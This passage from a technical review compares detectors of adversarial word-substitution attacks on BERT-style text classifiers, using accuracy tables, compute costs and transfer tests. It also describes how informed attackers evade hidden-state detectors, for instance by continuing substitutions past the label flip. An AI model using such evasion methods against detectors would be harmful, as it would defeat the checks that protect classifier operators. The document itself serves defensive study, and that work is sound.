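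They call the trace it detects a "residue". They argue that a well-trained encoder packs class information into the few directions along which the vectors vary most. An attack has to move a review along these directions to flip the label, but it also disturbs other directions that the classifier ignores. When the directions are ranked by how much the vectors vary along them, this effect should be clearest in the middle, because the encoder suppresses almost all variation in the last ones.

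To test this, they ordered the directions by variance and trained a new detector on each group of five neighbouring directions. On a classifier that recognises emotions in tweets, the first few directions were the most useful for predicting the emotion, while the fifth to tenth were the most useful for detecting attacks.

Raina and Gales generated their attacks on IMDB with a version of PWWS that replaces 25 words, flipping 70% of BERT's correct predictions. They trained the detector on the 25,000 training reviews and an altered version of each, then tested it on reviews from the test half. With each detector's threshold set to maximize its F1, theirs scored 0.91, compared with 0.87 for FGWS, 0.77 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.68 for perplexity. Perplexity did barely better than flagging every review, which gives an F1 of 0.67 in a balanced test.

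Learning a direction from attack examples gave an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for Mahalanobis distance. This comparison is especially informative because both detectors use the classifier's internal vectors and the same data split. The test also included altered reviews that did not fool BERT and clean reviews that BERT misclassified, so a detector that only recognised BERT's errors would have done poorly.

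The attack was easier to detect than some others, though. It aimed for 25 replacements in each review, about 16% of the words in the median IMDB review, instead of stopping when the label flipped. On tweets, cutting replacements from six to three lowered the detector's F1 from 0.84 to 0.80.

The residue also depends on words being discrete. Raina and Gales ran an artificial attack that shifted the tweets' input vectors slightly instead of exchanging words. It fooled the classifier about as often as word substitution did, but moved the vectors only about a tenth as far. The detector's F1 fell to 0.67, no better than flagging everything. This limits the explanation but isn't a practical weakness, because a real attacker can't submit such vectors to a text classifier.

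### Training the classifier and detector together

The detectors so far leave the victim classifier unchanged. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, instead trained one BERT model for both tasks. Their system, ADFAR, adds a second output layer beside the sentiment layer. Both layers read the same summary vector h, and training minimises the sum of their losses:

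L = L(sentiment) + L(detection).

The encoder therefore learns to put clear evidence of substitutions in its vector, whereas Raina and Gales have to look for that evidence in a vector trained only for sentiment. However, the operator must retrain the classifier, and attacks made for the old model may not fool the new one.

ADFAR replaces about 30% of the words in each review it flags with randomly chosen synonyms, giving preference to rare words as targets and common words as replacements, and then classifies the result. Reviews that it doesn't flag keep the label they were first given. Under attack from TextFooler on IMDB, this raised BERT's accuracy from 12.4% to 89.2%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at about 92%. Processing a short review took 15% longer than with BERT alone.

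Most of the protection came from the random synonyms. On SST-2, applying them to every sentence gave 82.6% accuracy under attack and 90.6% without one. Adding the detector lowered accuracy under attack to 73.8% and raised accuracy without an attack to 92.3%. The detector avoids unnecessary rewrites of clean sentences, but any altered sentence it misses is not rewritten either.

Bao and colleagues compared ADFAR's detector with DISP on 500 clean and 500 adversarial texts from each of two datasets. They counted DISP as flagging a text if it marked at least one token as altered. A machine-readable copy of their preprint contains two impossible figures for DISP. For short film reviews, it gives a precision of 68.0%, a true positive rate of 92.0% and an F1 of 13.2%, but the first two imply an F1 of 78.2%. For SST-2, it gives a precision of 39.5% and a true positive rate of 94.2%. At those rates,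 DISP would catch 471 attacks and raise about 721 false alarms, but there were only 500 clean texts. A precision of 59.5% would fit the reported F1 of 72.9%. Both errors look like misread digits. The table below uses the corrected values, and its false positive rates are calculated from the other figures.

| Dataset and detector | Precision | TPR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, DISP | 68.0 | 92.0 | 43 | 78.2 |
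| Short film reviews, ADFAR | 90.1 | 84.0 | 9 | 86.9 |
| SST-2, DISP | 59.5 | 94.2 | 64 | 72.9 |
| SST-2, ADFAR | 88.0 | 90.0 | 12 | 88.9 |

DISP caught more attacks than ADFAR on both datasets but also produced far more false positives, as expected from its one-token rule. Requiring two or three suspicious tokens would lower both its detection rate and its false positive rate. The comparison therefore doesn't show which detector catches more attacks at the same false positive rate.

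### Does the detector need the victim's hidden states?

Most of the same researchers later dropped the shared encoder. In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a separate BERT model to label texts as clean or adversarial. This model takes only the review as input and uses nothing from the victim classifier.

This detector, trained and tested on TextFooler's attacks, was 93.0% accurate on IMDB. It caught 86.6% of the adversarial reviews, and its precision of 99.3% implies that it wrongly flagged about 3 of the 500 clean ones. If 1% of incoming reviews were adversarial, more than half of its flags would be correct, but this estimate is rough because it is based on so few false alarms. On SST-2, the detector caught 90.2% of the attacks but flagged about 21% of the clean sentences.

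Wang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack. The one trained on BERT-ATTACK's examples caught 83.9% of the IMDB reviews altered by that attack. BERT-ATTACK mostly inserts common words, so this detector can't have relied on rare words alone. It may have learned to recognise clumsy wording. One attack changed "couldn't have done any better" to "couldn't have done any best". The grammar check found no new error, but a version of the detector trained on several attacks gave the sentence a 97.6% probability of being adversarial.

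Given these results, a detector that needs access to the victim should beat a separate text classifier trained on the same attacks. None of these experiments compares the two directly. The studies that use the victim's hidden states attacked different classifiers, and Liu and colleagues and Tonni and Dras used the genetic attack instead of TextFooler, so the results don't prove that hidden states are useless.

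Labelled attacks also take a long time to produce. With 100 examples, Wang and colleagues' detector was only 74.6% accurate against TextFooler, and it kept improving noticeably until it had 4,000. 100 examples were enough for 95.0% accuracy against a character-level attack. The slowest attack in Yoo and colleagues' experiments would take about 35 hours to produce 4,000 altered IMDB reviews. The operator has to repeat this work after replacing the classifier or adding a new type of attack.

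### Learning an attack's habits

Hidden states contain information about both whether and how an attacker altered a text. In *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021) summarised each layer of a victim classifier by the mean and variance of its activations. They trained logistic regressions on these values to answer three questions about adversarial texts from eleven attacks. The victims were BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, trained on SST and four other datasets.

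The regressions were 74% accurate at predicting whether the attacker had access to the model's internals, 75% at predicting whether the attack changed words or characters, and 78% at predicting whether it used linguistic constraints to keep the text natural. Guessing would be 50% accurate. Xie and colleagues did not try to identify which specific attack was used.

The groups behind these questions are less meaningful than their names suggest. TextFooler and the genetic attack use the model's probabilities, which the definitions count as inside access, but the list of attacks puts both in the group without it. The group with access contains only HotFlip and TextBugger, so the regression may have just learned to recognise those two. The three attacks without linguistic constraints all alter characters, so the 78% may largely come from recognising misspellings. Leaving one attack out of the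 training data and testing on it would show whether the regression had learned the general property.

The same method was also almost useless on datasets it wasn't trained on. When Xie and colleagues trained on one collection of texts and tested on another, average accuracy fell to between 50% and 55%. Vectors from a general-purpose BERT model gave between 54% and 63%, although they were less accurate than the two statistics per layer within a single dataset.

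Tonni and Dras, like Liu and colleagues, left misclassified reviews out of their clean sets, so part of the accuracy of LID, MDRE and NNIF may come from detecting the classifier's errors rather than the attacks. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, BERT misclassified 1,774 unaltered test reviews. Running the detectors on these reviews would show how often they mistake an ordinary error for an attack.

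Better training data could make a detector less likely to rely on such shortcuts. Researchers could label original reviews as clean even when the classifier gets them wrong, and include altered reviews that failed to fool it. They could also add clean reviews with harmless synonyms, so that the detector doesn't learn to treat every unusual word as a sign of an attack. ADFAR's training data already contain randomly reworded versions of clean reviews, but Bao and colleagues use them only to train the sentiment layer. They train the detection layer on just the originals and TextFooler's altered versions, so it gets little training in distinguishing an attack from a harmless change of wording.

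## Masking words and measuring how the model reacts

FGWS replaces rare words in a review with common ones and checks whether the classifier's confidence falls. Several other detectors mask words instead, replacing each with a special blank token so that the classifier must judge the review without it.

This approach relies on most attacks stopping as soon as the label flips. The wrong label then depends on a few replaced words, and hiding one of them may restore the original label. An ordinary review usually contains several words that support its label, so hiding one has less effect.

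In the invented example described earlier, the greedy attack produced the review "The plot is muted and the ending feels soft", which the classifier labelled positive with 56% probability. Suppose the classifier also receives an unaltered positive review, "The plot is clever and the ending feels earned". The table shows made-up results of masking one word at a time. The logit difference is the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative".

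| Review | Masked word | Logit difference | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | none | 0.24 | 56% |
| Altered | "plot" | 0.14 | 53% |
| Altered | "soft" | −0.86 | 30% |
| Clean | none | 3.5 | 97% |
| Clean | "plot" | 3.4 | 97% |
| Clean | "earned" | 2.4 | 92% |

Masking "soft" lowers the probability by 26 percentage points and flips the label, while masking "earned" lowers it by only 5 points. Yet the logit difference falls by 1.1 in both cases. The changes in probability differ because the softmax function is steepest around 50%. A large change can therefore reflect only the model's low confidence, and masking a word in an unaltered, lukewarm review at 56% might change the probability just as much as in the altered one.

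A masking detector should therefore do better than the confidence baseline, which needs only one pass through the classifier. The main comparisons in the studies below do not include it.

### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

Hidden states might reveal a reaction that confidence does not. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure how far a review's vector moves when they mask a word. Their detector works as follows:

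1. Run the victim classifier on the review and average the last layer's hidden states over all tokens except the special ones. Call this vector e.
2. Rank the words by importance. In the most accurate version of GPS, a word's importance is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to its input vector, summed over its subword tokens. The loss uses the predicted label, since the operator doesn't know the true one.
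3. Mask each of the 20 most important words separately and compute the average vector again. Call it e′.
4. Record the word's sensitivity, s = 1 − cos(e, e′), where cos is the cosine similarity.
5. Arrange the sensitivities and importance scores in the order of the words, with zeros for all words outside the top 20.
6. Classify this sequence as clean or adversarial with a small LSTM that reads it in both directions.

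The LSTM has about 257,000 parameters and learns from labelled attacks. Tuck and Verma tested every combination of three datasets (IMDB, Yelp and AG-News), three attacks and two victim classifiers. One attack, DeepWordBug, introduces typing errors. The other two are TextFooler and a version of BERT-ATTACK that replaces whole words. The classifiers are RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later transformer that handles words and their positions separately. For each of the 18 combinations, they generated 5,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, half of them adversarial, and kept only successful attacks.

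The table gives the detectors' accuracy on IMDB in percent. The first four columns are versions of GPS that choose the words to mask in different ways. "Attention" ranks words by how much information flows from them through the network's attention weights, and Grad-SAM combines these weights with gradients. "Sharpness" is a competing detector that measures how much a small change to the input can raise the classifier's loss.

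| Victim and attack | Random | Attention | Grad-SAM | Gradient | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, TextFooler | 84.6 | 84.6 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| RoBERTa, BERT-ATTACK | 74.1 | 75.5 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa, DeepWordBug | 93.6 | 93.5 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 81.3 | 85.9 |
| DeBERTa, TextFooler | 73.1 | 75.7 | 80.3 | 85.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| DeBERTa, BERT-ATTACK | 60.6 | 62.1 | 69.8 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 79.7 |
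| DeBERTa, DeepWordBug | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 96.8 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

Tuck and Verma report a detection accuracy of over 85%. That holds for the average over all 18 combinations, which is 88.5% for the gradient version, but five of the six results for BERT-ATTACK are below 85%. On IMDB, the sharpness detector did better against BERT-ATTACK with both victim models.

GPS does not need to mask many words. Against BERT-ATTACK on RoBERTa, masking five words gave more than 98% of the F1 that masking 50 did. Gradients also find the replaced words fairly well. On Yelp, when an attack had changed up to six words, the 20 words ranked highest by gradient included more than 80% of them. But methods that are better at finding the replaced words don't always detect attacks more accurately. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.90 on AG-News and 0.72 on Yelp, but only 0.26 on IMDB, which was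 not statistically significant.

When the program used gradients to choose the words, masking a word moved the average vector by 0.028 in adversarial texts and 0.014 in clean ones. When it chose words at random, the figures were 0.026 and 0.013, practically the same ratio. Twenty random words are about an eighth of the median IMDB review, so the attack would have left most of them unchanged. The vector of an adversarial review therefore seems less stable as a whole, which does not support Tuck and Verma's claim that the replaced words themselves are unusually sensitive.

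If random words show the same average difference, the better accuracy of the gradient version needs another explanation. One candidate is the second number that GPS records for each word. For a two-class classifier that gives its predicted label the probability p, the gradient of the loss is

∇(−ln p) = −(1 − p) ∇d,

where d is the logit difference in favour of that label. The factor 1 − p is exactly the score of the confidence baseline, so the importance scores tell the LSTM how confident the classifier is. The random version gives every chosen word an importance of 1, which removes this clue.

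Grad-SAM uses the gradient of the logit, which does not contain this factor. It was almost as accurate as the gradient version on RoBERTa but clearly worse on DeBERTa against the two word-level attacks, so confidence may explain part of the advantage, but not all of it. Training the LSTM separately on the importance scores and on the sensitivities would show how much the hidden states contribute.

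### A fixed vector and plain gradients

UAPAD, a detector by Gao and colleagues, tests a review's stability without choosing any words. It uses a "universal adversarial perturbation", a single vector that changes a classifier's label for most texts when added to their input vectors. Computing this vector requires neither the classifier's training reviews nor examples of attacks. The researchers start with texts from an unrelated dataset and adjust their input vectors until the classifier is more than 85% confident about each. They then adjust the perturbation δ in small gradient steps that raise the loss on all these inputs, while keeping the length of δ fixed.

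For a new review x, the detector compares two predictions,

y = f(x) and y′ = f(x + wδ),

and flags the review if the labels differ. The weight w is 0.5 in all the experiments. It has to be large enough to push a review near the boundary across it but too small to move most ordinary reviews that far. UAPAD therefore watches an output, not a hidden state, although the operator must be able to feed altered vectors into the classifier.

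Gao and colleagues stop adjusting the vector when it pushes most predictions to one fixed label. In sentiment classification, a vector that pushes reviews towards "positive" can't flip a review that the classifier already labels positive, so a two-class detector would seem to need a second vector for the other direction. They describe only one vector and do not discuss this problem.

On SST-2, UAPAD detected TextFooler attacks with 83.7% accuracy and RDE with 78.0%. In a balanced test, their accuracy and F1 scores imply that UAPAD caught about 80% of the attacks and flagged 13% of the clean sentences, while RDE caught 61% and flagged 5%. RDE would catch more attacks with a looser threshold, so these results are not clear evidence that UAPAD is better.

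The IMDB figures are harder to use because they seem inconsistent. Gao and colleagues report that UAPAD had an accuracy of 84.1% and an F1 of 72.6% against TextFooler. In a balanced test, that accuracy implies an F1 of at least about 81%, unless the three runs behind each average differed greatly. When they added failed attacks to the test, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 78.3% on IMDB and from 83.7% to 80.7% on SST-2.

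Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, leave the review as it is and use only gradients. They reason that an attacker changes the words with the most influence on the label, so unusual influence may point to replacements. The influence of a word on the predicted label y, called its saliency, is

r = |∂F_y / ∂w|,

where F_y is the probability of y and w the word's input vector. The program averages the derivatives over the numbers in w to get one score per word.

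TextShield computes the scores in four ways. The first uses the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive gradients. Layerwise relevance propagation compares the review with a neutral input. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a vector of zeros to the word's actual vector. A separate LSTM processes each sequence of scores, and a final layer combines the four results.

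These scores also reflect the model's confidence, because the derivative of a probability p contains the factor p(1 − p). That factor is about 13 times as large at 56% as at 98%.

TextShield's F1 was between 91.8% and 96.6% on IMDB reviews that four attacks had altered to fool BERT. Shen and colleagues list 87.5% to 95.0% for WDR, a detector that uses only the classifier's outputs, but they copied those figures from the WDR paper, so the two detectors were not tested on the same reviews. Results for TextShield also vary between studies. Because no official code was available, Tuck and Verma rebuilt TextShield from its description, and their version was only 87.0% accurate against TextFooler on RoBERTa and 75.6% on DeBERTa.

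TextShield also tries to repair the reviews it flags. It replaces the most salient words with their most common synonyms and runs the classifier again. Under the PWWS attack, this raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 40.7% to 88.6%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.3% to 88.3%.

### Detectors that watch only the outputs

WDR ("word-level differential reaction"), which Mosca and colleagues published in 2022, deletes each word of a review in turn and records how the classifier's output changes. A second classifier learns from these changes to tell clean reviews from adversarial ones. A convenient measure of the output is the margin

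f(x′)_y − max f(x′)_j, over all j ≠ y,

where x′ is the edited review and y the label of the review as received. The margin is negative if the edit flips the label. With the made-up numbers above, masking "soft" in the altered review gives 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, and masking "earned" in the clean one gives 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84.

Other detectors reword the review without trying to find the replaced words. RSV, NNIF's strongest competitor in Tonni and Dras's experiments, flags a review if most of its randomly reworded versions get a different label. Suppose that random synonyms restore the label an adversarial review had before the attack in 70% of versions. If the versions were independent, a majority vote of 25 would restore it about 98% of the time. But the versions share most of their words, so their errors coincide and voting helps less. VoteTRANS, a 2023 detector, also replaces words with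 synonyms and votes, but it goes through the review word by word. It needs only the classifier's labels, so it can protect a service that doesn't reveal probabilities.

A blank or a missing word can confuse a classifier even in an ordinary review. MLMD ("masked language model-based detection") avoids this by filling each blank with a plausible word. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, mask every word in turn, let RoBERTa suggest the three most likely words for the gap, and run the victim classifier on all three versions. The suspicion score is

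S = (number of versions with a different label) / (number of versions).

A review of 161 words has 483 versions. If 60 of them change the label, S is 60/483, or about 0.12. For most clean texts, S was close to zero.

Masking every word is wasteful because most words never change the label. In each test on BERT, Zhang and colleagues could ignore at least 70% of the words with little effect on detection. They could identify these words only after running the full detector, MLMD, so they built a successor, GradMLMD, that uses gradients to predict them and processes only the 30% of words with the largest gradients. On average, 86% of the words GradMLMD skipped were ones MLMD could ignore, compared with at least 70% if words were skipped at random. Still, GradMLMD's F1 was usually within half a percentage point of MLMD's.

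Filling in the masked words improves detection. When Zhang and colleagues left them blank, detection accuracy against TextFooler on IMDB fell from 95.0% to 93.1% for BERT and from 92.1% to 89.2% for a convolutional network. Training RoBERTa further on texts like those it had to fill in added an average of 1.4 percentage points across AG-News and IMDB.

The table shows percentage accuracy on attacks against BERT. Each test uses 500 clean and 500 adversarial texts. GradMask, a detector from 2022, uses gradients to choose one or a few words, masks them all at once, and measures how much the model's confidence falls.

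| Detector | IMDB, PWWS | IMDB, TextFooler | SST-2, PWWS | SST-2, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 89.2 | 88.0 | 82.1 | 76.9 |
| WDR | 94.6 | 94.8 | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| GradMask | 94.3 | 92.2 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| MLMD | 94.3 | 94.6 | 83.7 | 87.4 |

MLMD was no better than WDR on IMDB, but on SST-2 it was 8.4 points more accurate against TextFooler. This fits the reasoning behind MLMD. Deleting one word from a short sentence, like those in SST-2, can remove most of the evidence for the label even when nobody has tampered with the text, while a plausible replacement keeps more of that evidence.

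### RTD-Guard

Zhu and colleagues find suspicious words with a network that already has practice at finding replacements. ELECTRA, a transformer from 2020, learned from text in which a smaller language model had replaced some of the tokens. For each token, one part of ELECTRA, the discriminator, estimates the probability that it is a replacement. RTD-Guard ("replaced token detection") uses this discriminator without any further training:

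1. Compute the replacement probability of every token.
2. Mask the five tokens with the highest probabilities, all at once.
3. Run the victim classifier on the review as received and on the masked version.
4. Flag the review if the squared change in confidence is above 0.09, a change of 30 percentage points.

One AG-News text in the science and technology class reported that an e-mail scam had targeted the head of a police fraud squad. The attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT labelled the text as world news with 54% confidence. After RTD-Guard masked most of the altered phrase, BERT returned to the original class with 96% confidence.

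How the detector hides the suspicious tokens makes little difference. On AG-News, Zhu and colleagues tried masking them, deleting them, replacing them with an unknown-word token, and filling the gaps with a language model. Against TextFooler, all four versions caught between 97.5% and 97.8% of attacks at a 10% false positive rate. The choice of tokens matters more. When GradMask masks more words, it also hides the opinion words in clean reviews, and its false alarms increase. ELECTRA flags words that don't fit their context. In a clean review, these are more often names than opinion words, so masking several does less harm.

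RTD-Guard caught 98.0% of the IMDB reviews that BAE altered, far more than FGWS did. BAE and ELECTRA's training both take replacement words from a language model, which may help explain the result.

### What hidden states add

Zhu and colleagues compared hidden-state and output detectors on the attacks that Yoo and colleagues generated against BERT. The table gives each detector's AUC on IMDB in percent. The plain Gaussian and RDE use hidden states, GradMask uses gradients and outputs, and WDR and RTD-Guard use only the victim model's outputs.

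| Attack | Plain Gaussian | RDE | GradMask | WDR | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.4 | 96.6 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 98.3 |
| PWWS | 92.3 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 98.0 |
| BAE | 93.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 95.7 | 98.1 |
| TF-adjusted | 95.8 | 98.0 | 95.9 | 96.8 | 96.5 |

RDE and WDR are about level on IMDB. Across all three datasets, WDR had the higher AUC in 10 of 12 comparisons, usually by one or two percentage points, but unlike RDE, it was trained on labelled attacks. RTD-Guard had the highest AUC in 11 of the 12, although it relies partly on ELECTRA's predictions about the wording. These results do not suggest that detecting these attacks requires hidden states.

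These results don't show that masking is necessary either. On attacks from the same benchmark, the confidence baseline in Chiang and Lee's experiments almost matched RTD-Guard's AUC for TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, though their clean reviews were slightly easier. RTD-Guard was far ahead only on TF-adjusted, where the choice of clean reviews may explain much of the gap. On the other three attacks, RTD-Guard's two passes through BERT and one through ELECTRA may therefore improve very little on checking the class probabilities once.

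In principle, a classifier's hidden states contain at least as much information as the outputs it computes from them. When a detector masks a word, the change in the logit difference measures movement along only one direction of BERT's summary vector. The other directions might contain traces of the attack, but they also change when the masked word is about the film's subject rather than the reviewer's opinion, so they might only add noise.

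A small change to GPS could show whether hidden states help detect attacks beyond what the logits provide. For the same 20 masked words in each review, researchers would record both the change in the logit difference and the movement of the hidden state. They would then train three copies of the same LSTM, one on the logit changes, one on the hidden-state movements and one on both, and give each copy the classifier's original confidence. If the copy trained on both caught no more attacks than the logit-only copy at the same false positive rate, the hidden states would add nothing. Tuck and Verma compared GPS only with detectors that also need access to the model's internals, so their results can't show whether the hidden states help.

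### The cost per review

The detectors differ much more in the compute they need than in accuracy. The table lists the number of passes each one needs for a review of 161 words, the median length on IMDB. A forward pass computes the classifier's output, and a backward pass computes gradients.

| Detector | Passes through the victim classifier | Other computation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence baseline | 1 forward | none |
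| RDE | 1 forward | comparison with stored training texts |
| UAPAD | 2 forward | none |
| RTD-Guard | 2 forward | 1 pass through ELECTRA |
| GradMask | 2 forward, 1 backward | none |
| GPS, 20 words | 21 forward, 1 backward | a small LSTM |
| GradMLMD | 148 forward, 1 backward | 49 passes through RoBERTa |
| WDR | 162 forward | a small classifier |
| MLMD | 484 forward | 161 passes through RoBERTa |

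Using one suggested word per gap instead of three reduces GradMLMD's forward passes from 148 to 50 and lowers its accuracy slightly. VoteTRANS needs passes in proportion to the review's length times the number of substitutions it tries, so Zhu and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. TextShield needs several backward passes, most of them for integrated gradients. Tuck and Verma used integrated gradients to rank words for GPS on news texts, which took 0.04 seconds per text with 10 steps along the path and 0.30 seconds with 100.

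Measured times partly agree with these counts. Zhu and colleagues timed the detectors on 2,444 news texts with a median length of 44 words. BERT alone took 8.9 seconds. WDR took 384.1 seconds, 43 times as long, which is about what one pass per word would take. RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds, four times as long as BERT alone, though Zhu and colleagues call this only marginally more. About half of RTD-Guard's time goes to running ELECTRA, whose large version has 335 million parameters. Using the smallest version, which has 14 million, reduces the total to 28.8 seconds but lowers the share of PWWS's attacks caught on IMDB from 98.1% to 92.8%.

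The other running times depend heavily on the software. RDE needs only one pass through the classifier, but it took 7 times as long as BERT alone in Zhu and colleagues' test and 24 times as long in Gao and colleagues' test on IMDB. Either figure may include the time for fitting the model, which an operator does only once. UAPAD added only 6% to the running time on IMDB because its two passes run in parallel. It still doubles the computation, so a service whose processors are already busy would slow down by more than 6%.

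An operator could reduce the computation needed for the slower detectors by running the confidence baseline first and masking words only in reviews that the classifier labels with low confidence. BERT labels most ordinary reviews with high confidence, so few would need the second check. But this would miss attacks like Yin and colleagues', which continue until the classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence.

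## Testing detectors on new attacks, informed attackers and other models

Most of the scores so far come from detectors tested under the conditions they were built for. In practice, an attacker may use a different attack or know about the detector, and the operator may replace the classifier. Before relying on a detector, an operator should test it on attacks it was not trained on, against an attacker who knows how it works, and on the model that will classify the reviews.

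### Training on one attack and testing on another

Tuck and Verma tested three detectors after changing the dataset, the attack or the victim classifier from the one used in training. The first was GPS, which masks influential words and measures how far the review's vector moves. The others were TextShield and the sharpness detector.

They compare each result with the detector's score under its training condition, but the difference also reflects how hard each attack is to detect. For example, GPS trained on BERT-ATTACK had a higher F1 on TextFooler (87.5%) than on BERT-ATTACK (84.4%), but GPS trained on TextFooler reached 90.4% there. The table therefore compares each detector with a version trained on the condition used in the test. The GPS columns give F1 in percent, and the last two columns give the change in percentage points caused by training on a different condition.

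| Trained on | Tested on | GPS, right training | GPS, wrong training | TextShield, change | Sharpness, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | IMDB | 90.2 | 87.8 | −1.6 | −13.1 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 88.3 | 85.5 | +1.0 | −14.8 |
| TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | 84.4 | 83.9 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler | 90.4 | 87.5 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Typing errors | TextFooler | 90.4 | 87.5 | −2.5 | 0.0 |
| Typing errors | BERT-ATTACK | 84.4 | 64.9 | −7.8 | 0.0 |
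| RoBERTa | DeBERTa | 85.2 | 82.7 | +0.9 | −8.3 |
| DeBERTa | RoBERTa | 88.6 | 88.0 | −3.7 | −6.1 |

GPS lost less than three points in every row but one. In the exception, it was trained only on typing errors and did badly on BERT-ATTACK, which inserts common, correctly spelled words. Tuck and Verma attribute this to detectors transferring poorly from weaker attacks to stronger ones, but that explanation is incomplete, because the same detector lost only 2.9 points on TextFooler.

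An F1 of 64.9% is slightly below the 67% that a program would get by flagging every text in a balanced test, but the detector may still have learned something. A detector that catches 50% of the attacks and flags 4% of the clean texts would get about this score, and lowering its threshold might solve much of the problem. A detector that catches 92% of the attacks and flags 91% of the clean texts would also get about this score, but it would be useless at that threshold.

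The sharpness detector uses a fixed threshold, which can fail to transfer. Its F1 on each word-level attack was the same whichever attack supplied the training examples, but it fell by 6 to 15 points on another dataset or classifier. Clean texts may have a different typical sharpness there, in which case choosing a new threshold on clean texts would recover some of the loss.

These results support using GPS to detect a word-level attack it hasn't seen, as long as it was trained on a similar one. They don't show how well it would detect an attack with a very different strategy, because TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK both rank words by importance and stop when the label flips. Tuck and Verma also kept only the examples where the attack succeeded.

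There is less evidence of this kind for NNIF, the detector based on influential training reviews. In their main experiments, Tonni and Dras trained and tested it on the same attack, so its 89.9% accuracy on altered IMDB reviews is little evidence of how well it detects other attacks. When they repeated the experiment on another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, NNIF's accuracy on word substitutions fell to 73.5%, even though they retrained it. RSV, the synonym-voting method that had almost matched it on IMDB, fell from 88.8% to 60.5%.

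### Detectors that learn only from clean reviews

RDE and LAROUSSE are fitted to the hidden states of ordinary reviews, so every attack they are tested on is new. Yoo and colleagues also tested RDE on an attack that introduces typing errors, and it still worked, but less well. On IMDB, its AUC was 91.0% for BERT and 92.9% for RoBERTa, compared with at least 95.2% on every word-level attack.

A detector's average performance can hide large differences between attacks. In Colombo and colleagues' tests on BERT, LAROUSSE's false positive rate averaged about 32%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. On SST-2, the rate was lowest for TF-adjusted and highest for an attack that introduces typos.

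As with RDE, the good result for TF-adjusted may come from the classifier's uncertainty about the few sentences that this attack can flip, rather than from the substitutions.

An attacker can choose the attack that the detector handles worst, so the worst result matters more than the average. The attack's own success rate matters too. The share of attacked reviews that both mislead the classifier and escape the detector is

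success rate × (1 − TPR).

In Yoo and colleagues' tests of RDE with BERT on IMDB, with 10% of clean reviews flagged, this figure is 11.8% for PWWS, 4.0% for BAE, 3.4% for TextFooler and 0.1% for TF-adjusted. PWWS would therefore be the best of the four for the attacker, but it has the fewest constraints, and many of its reviews might fail a check by human readers.

Adding a second detector may help with attacks that the first detects poorly. Colombo and colleagues found that language-model perplexity was much worse than LAROUSSE overall but competitive with it on two of the nine attacks. They suggest combining different scores, though each added detector produces its own false alarms.

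### Attackers who know about the detector

Yoo and colleagues tested RDE against an attacker who knew how it worked but had no access to the classifier's parameters. This attacker kept replacing words after the label flipped, until the classifier gave the wrong label a probability of more than 90%. The altered review then lies closer to the ordinary reviews of the wrong class. The table gives the AUC on IMDB in percent, with this attacker labelled "Informed".

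| Attack and victim | RDE, ordinary attack | RDE, informed | RDE after fine-tuning, informed | FGWS, informed | Perplexity, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 97.7 | 94.7 | 95.6 | 87.9 | 79.0 |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 98.6 | 92.9 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 84.4 |
| PWWS, BERT | 95.2 | 92.4 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 73.7 |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 97.2 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 95.3 | 81.7 |

RDE's AUC fell by 2.8 to 5.7 points, but the loss at a practical threshold may be much larger. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on ordinary attacks, detectors that model hidden states and had an AUC of about 93% to 94% on IMDB or news texts caught roughly 73% to 85% of attacks at a 10% false positive rate. RDE had caught 98.9% of TextFooler's ordinary attacks on RoBERTa, so with its AUC down to 92.9%, it could have missed many times as many attacked reviews. Yin and colleagues' attacks, which also continued after the label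 flipped, made RDE much less effective.

FGWS and perplexity detected the informed attacks more easily than the ordinary ones, probably because the informed attacks changed more words. With PWWS and RoBERTa, FGWS overtook RDE. This is a good reason to run a detector based on wording alongside one based on hidden states, since evading one can make an attack easier for the other to detect.

The third column shows the results of a countermeasure. Yoo and colleagues briefly trained the classifier to be uncertain about 80 ordinary adversarial reviews that had already been detected, which moved such reviews away from both classes, and then refitted RDE. This recovered between 28% and 64% of the lost AUC, and RoBERTa's accuracy on the sentiment task barely changed, from 95.1% to 95.2%. However, RDE then needs some attack examples, which it was designed to do without. The experiment also doesn't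 include an attacker who adapts again to the retrained classifier.

Yoo and colleagues say that an attacker with full access to the parameters could easily evade RDE. They approximated this case by continuing the attack until the classifier was almost certain of the wrong label. The resulting reviews evaded RDE, but they had more grammatical errors and higher perplexity, and were less similar to the originals. Yoo and colleagues conclude that human readers or other detectors could catch these reviews, but they didn't test this with human readers.

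*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) cites several studies in which attackers who knew about a hidden-state detector defeated it. For text, however, such evasion may require more edits or produce less natural writing.

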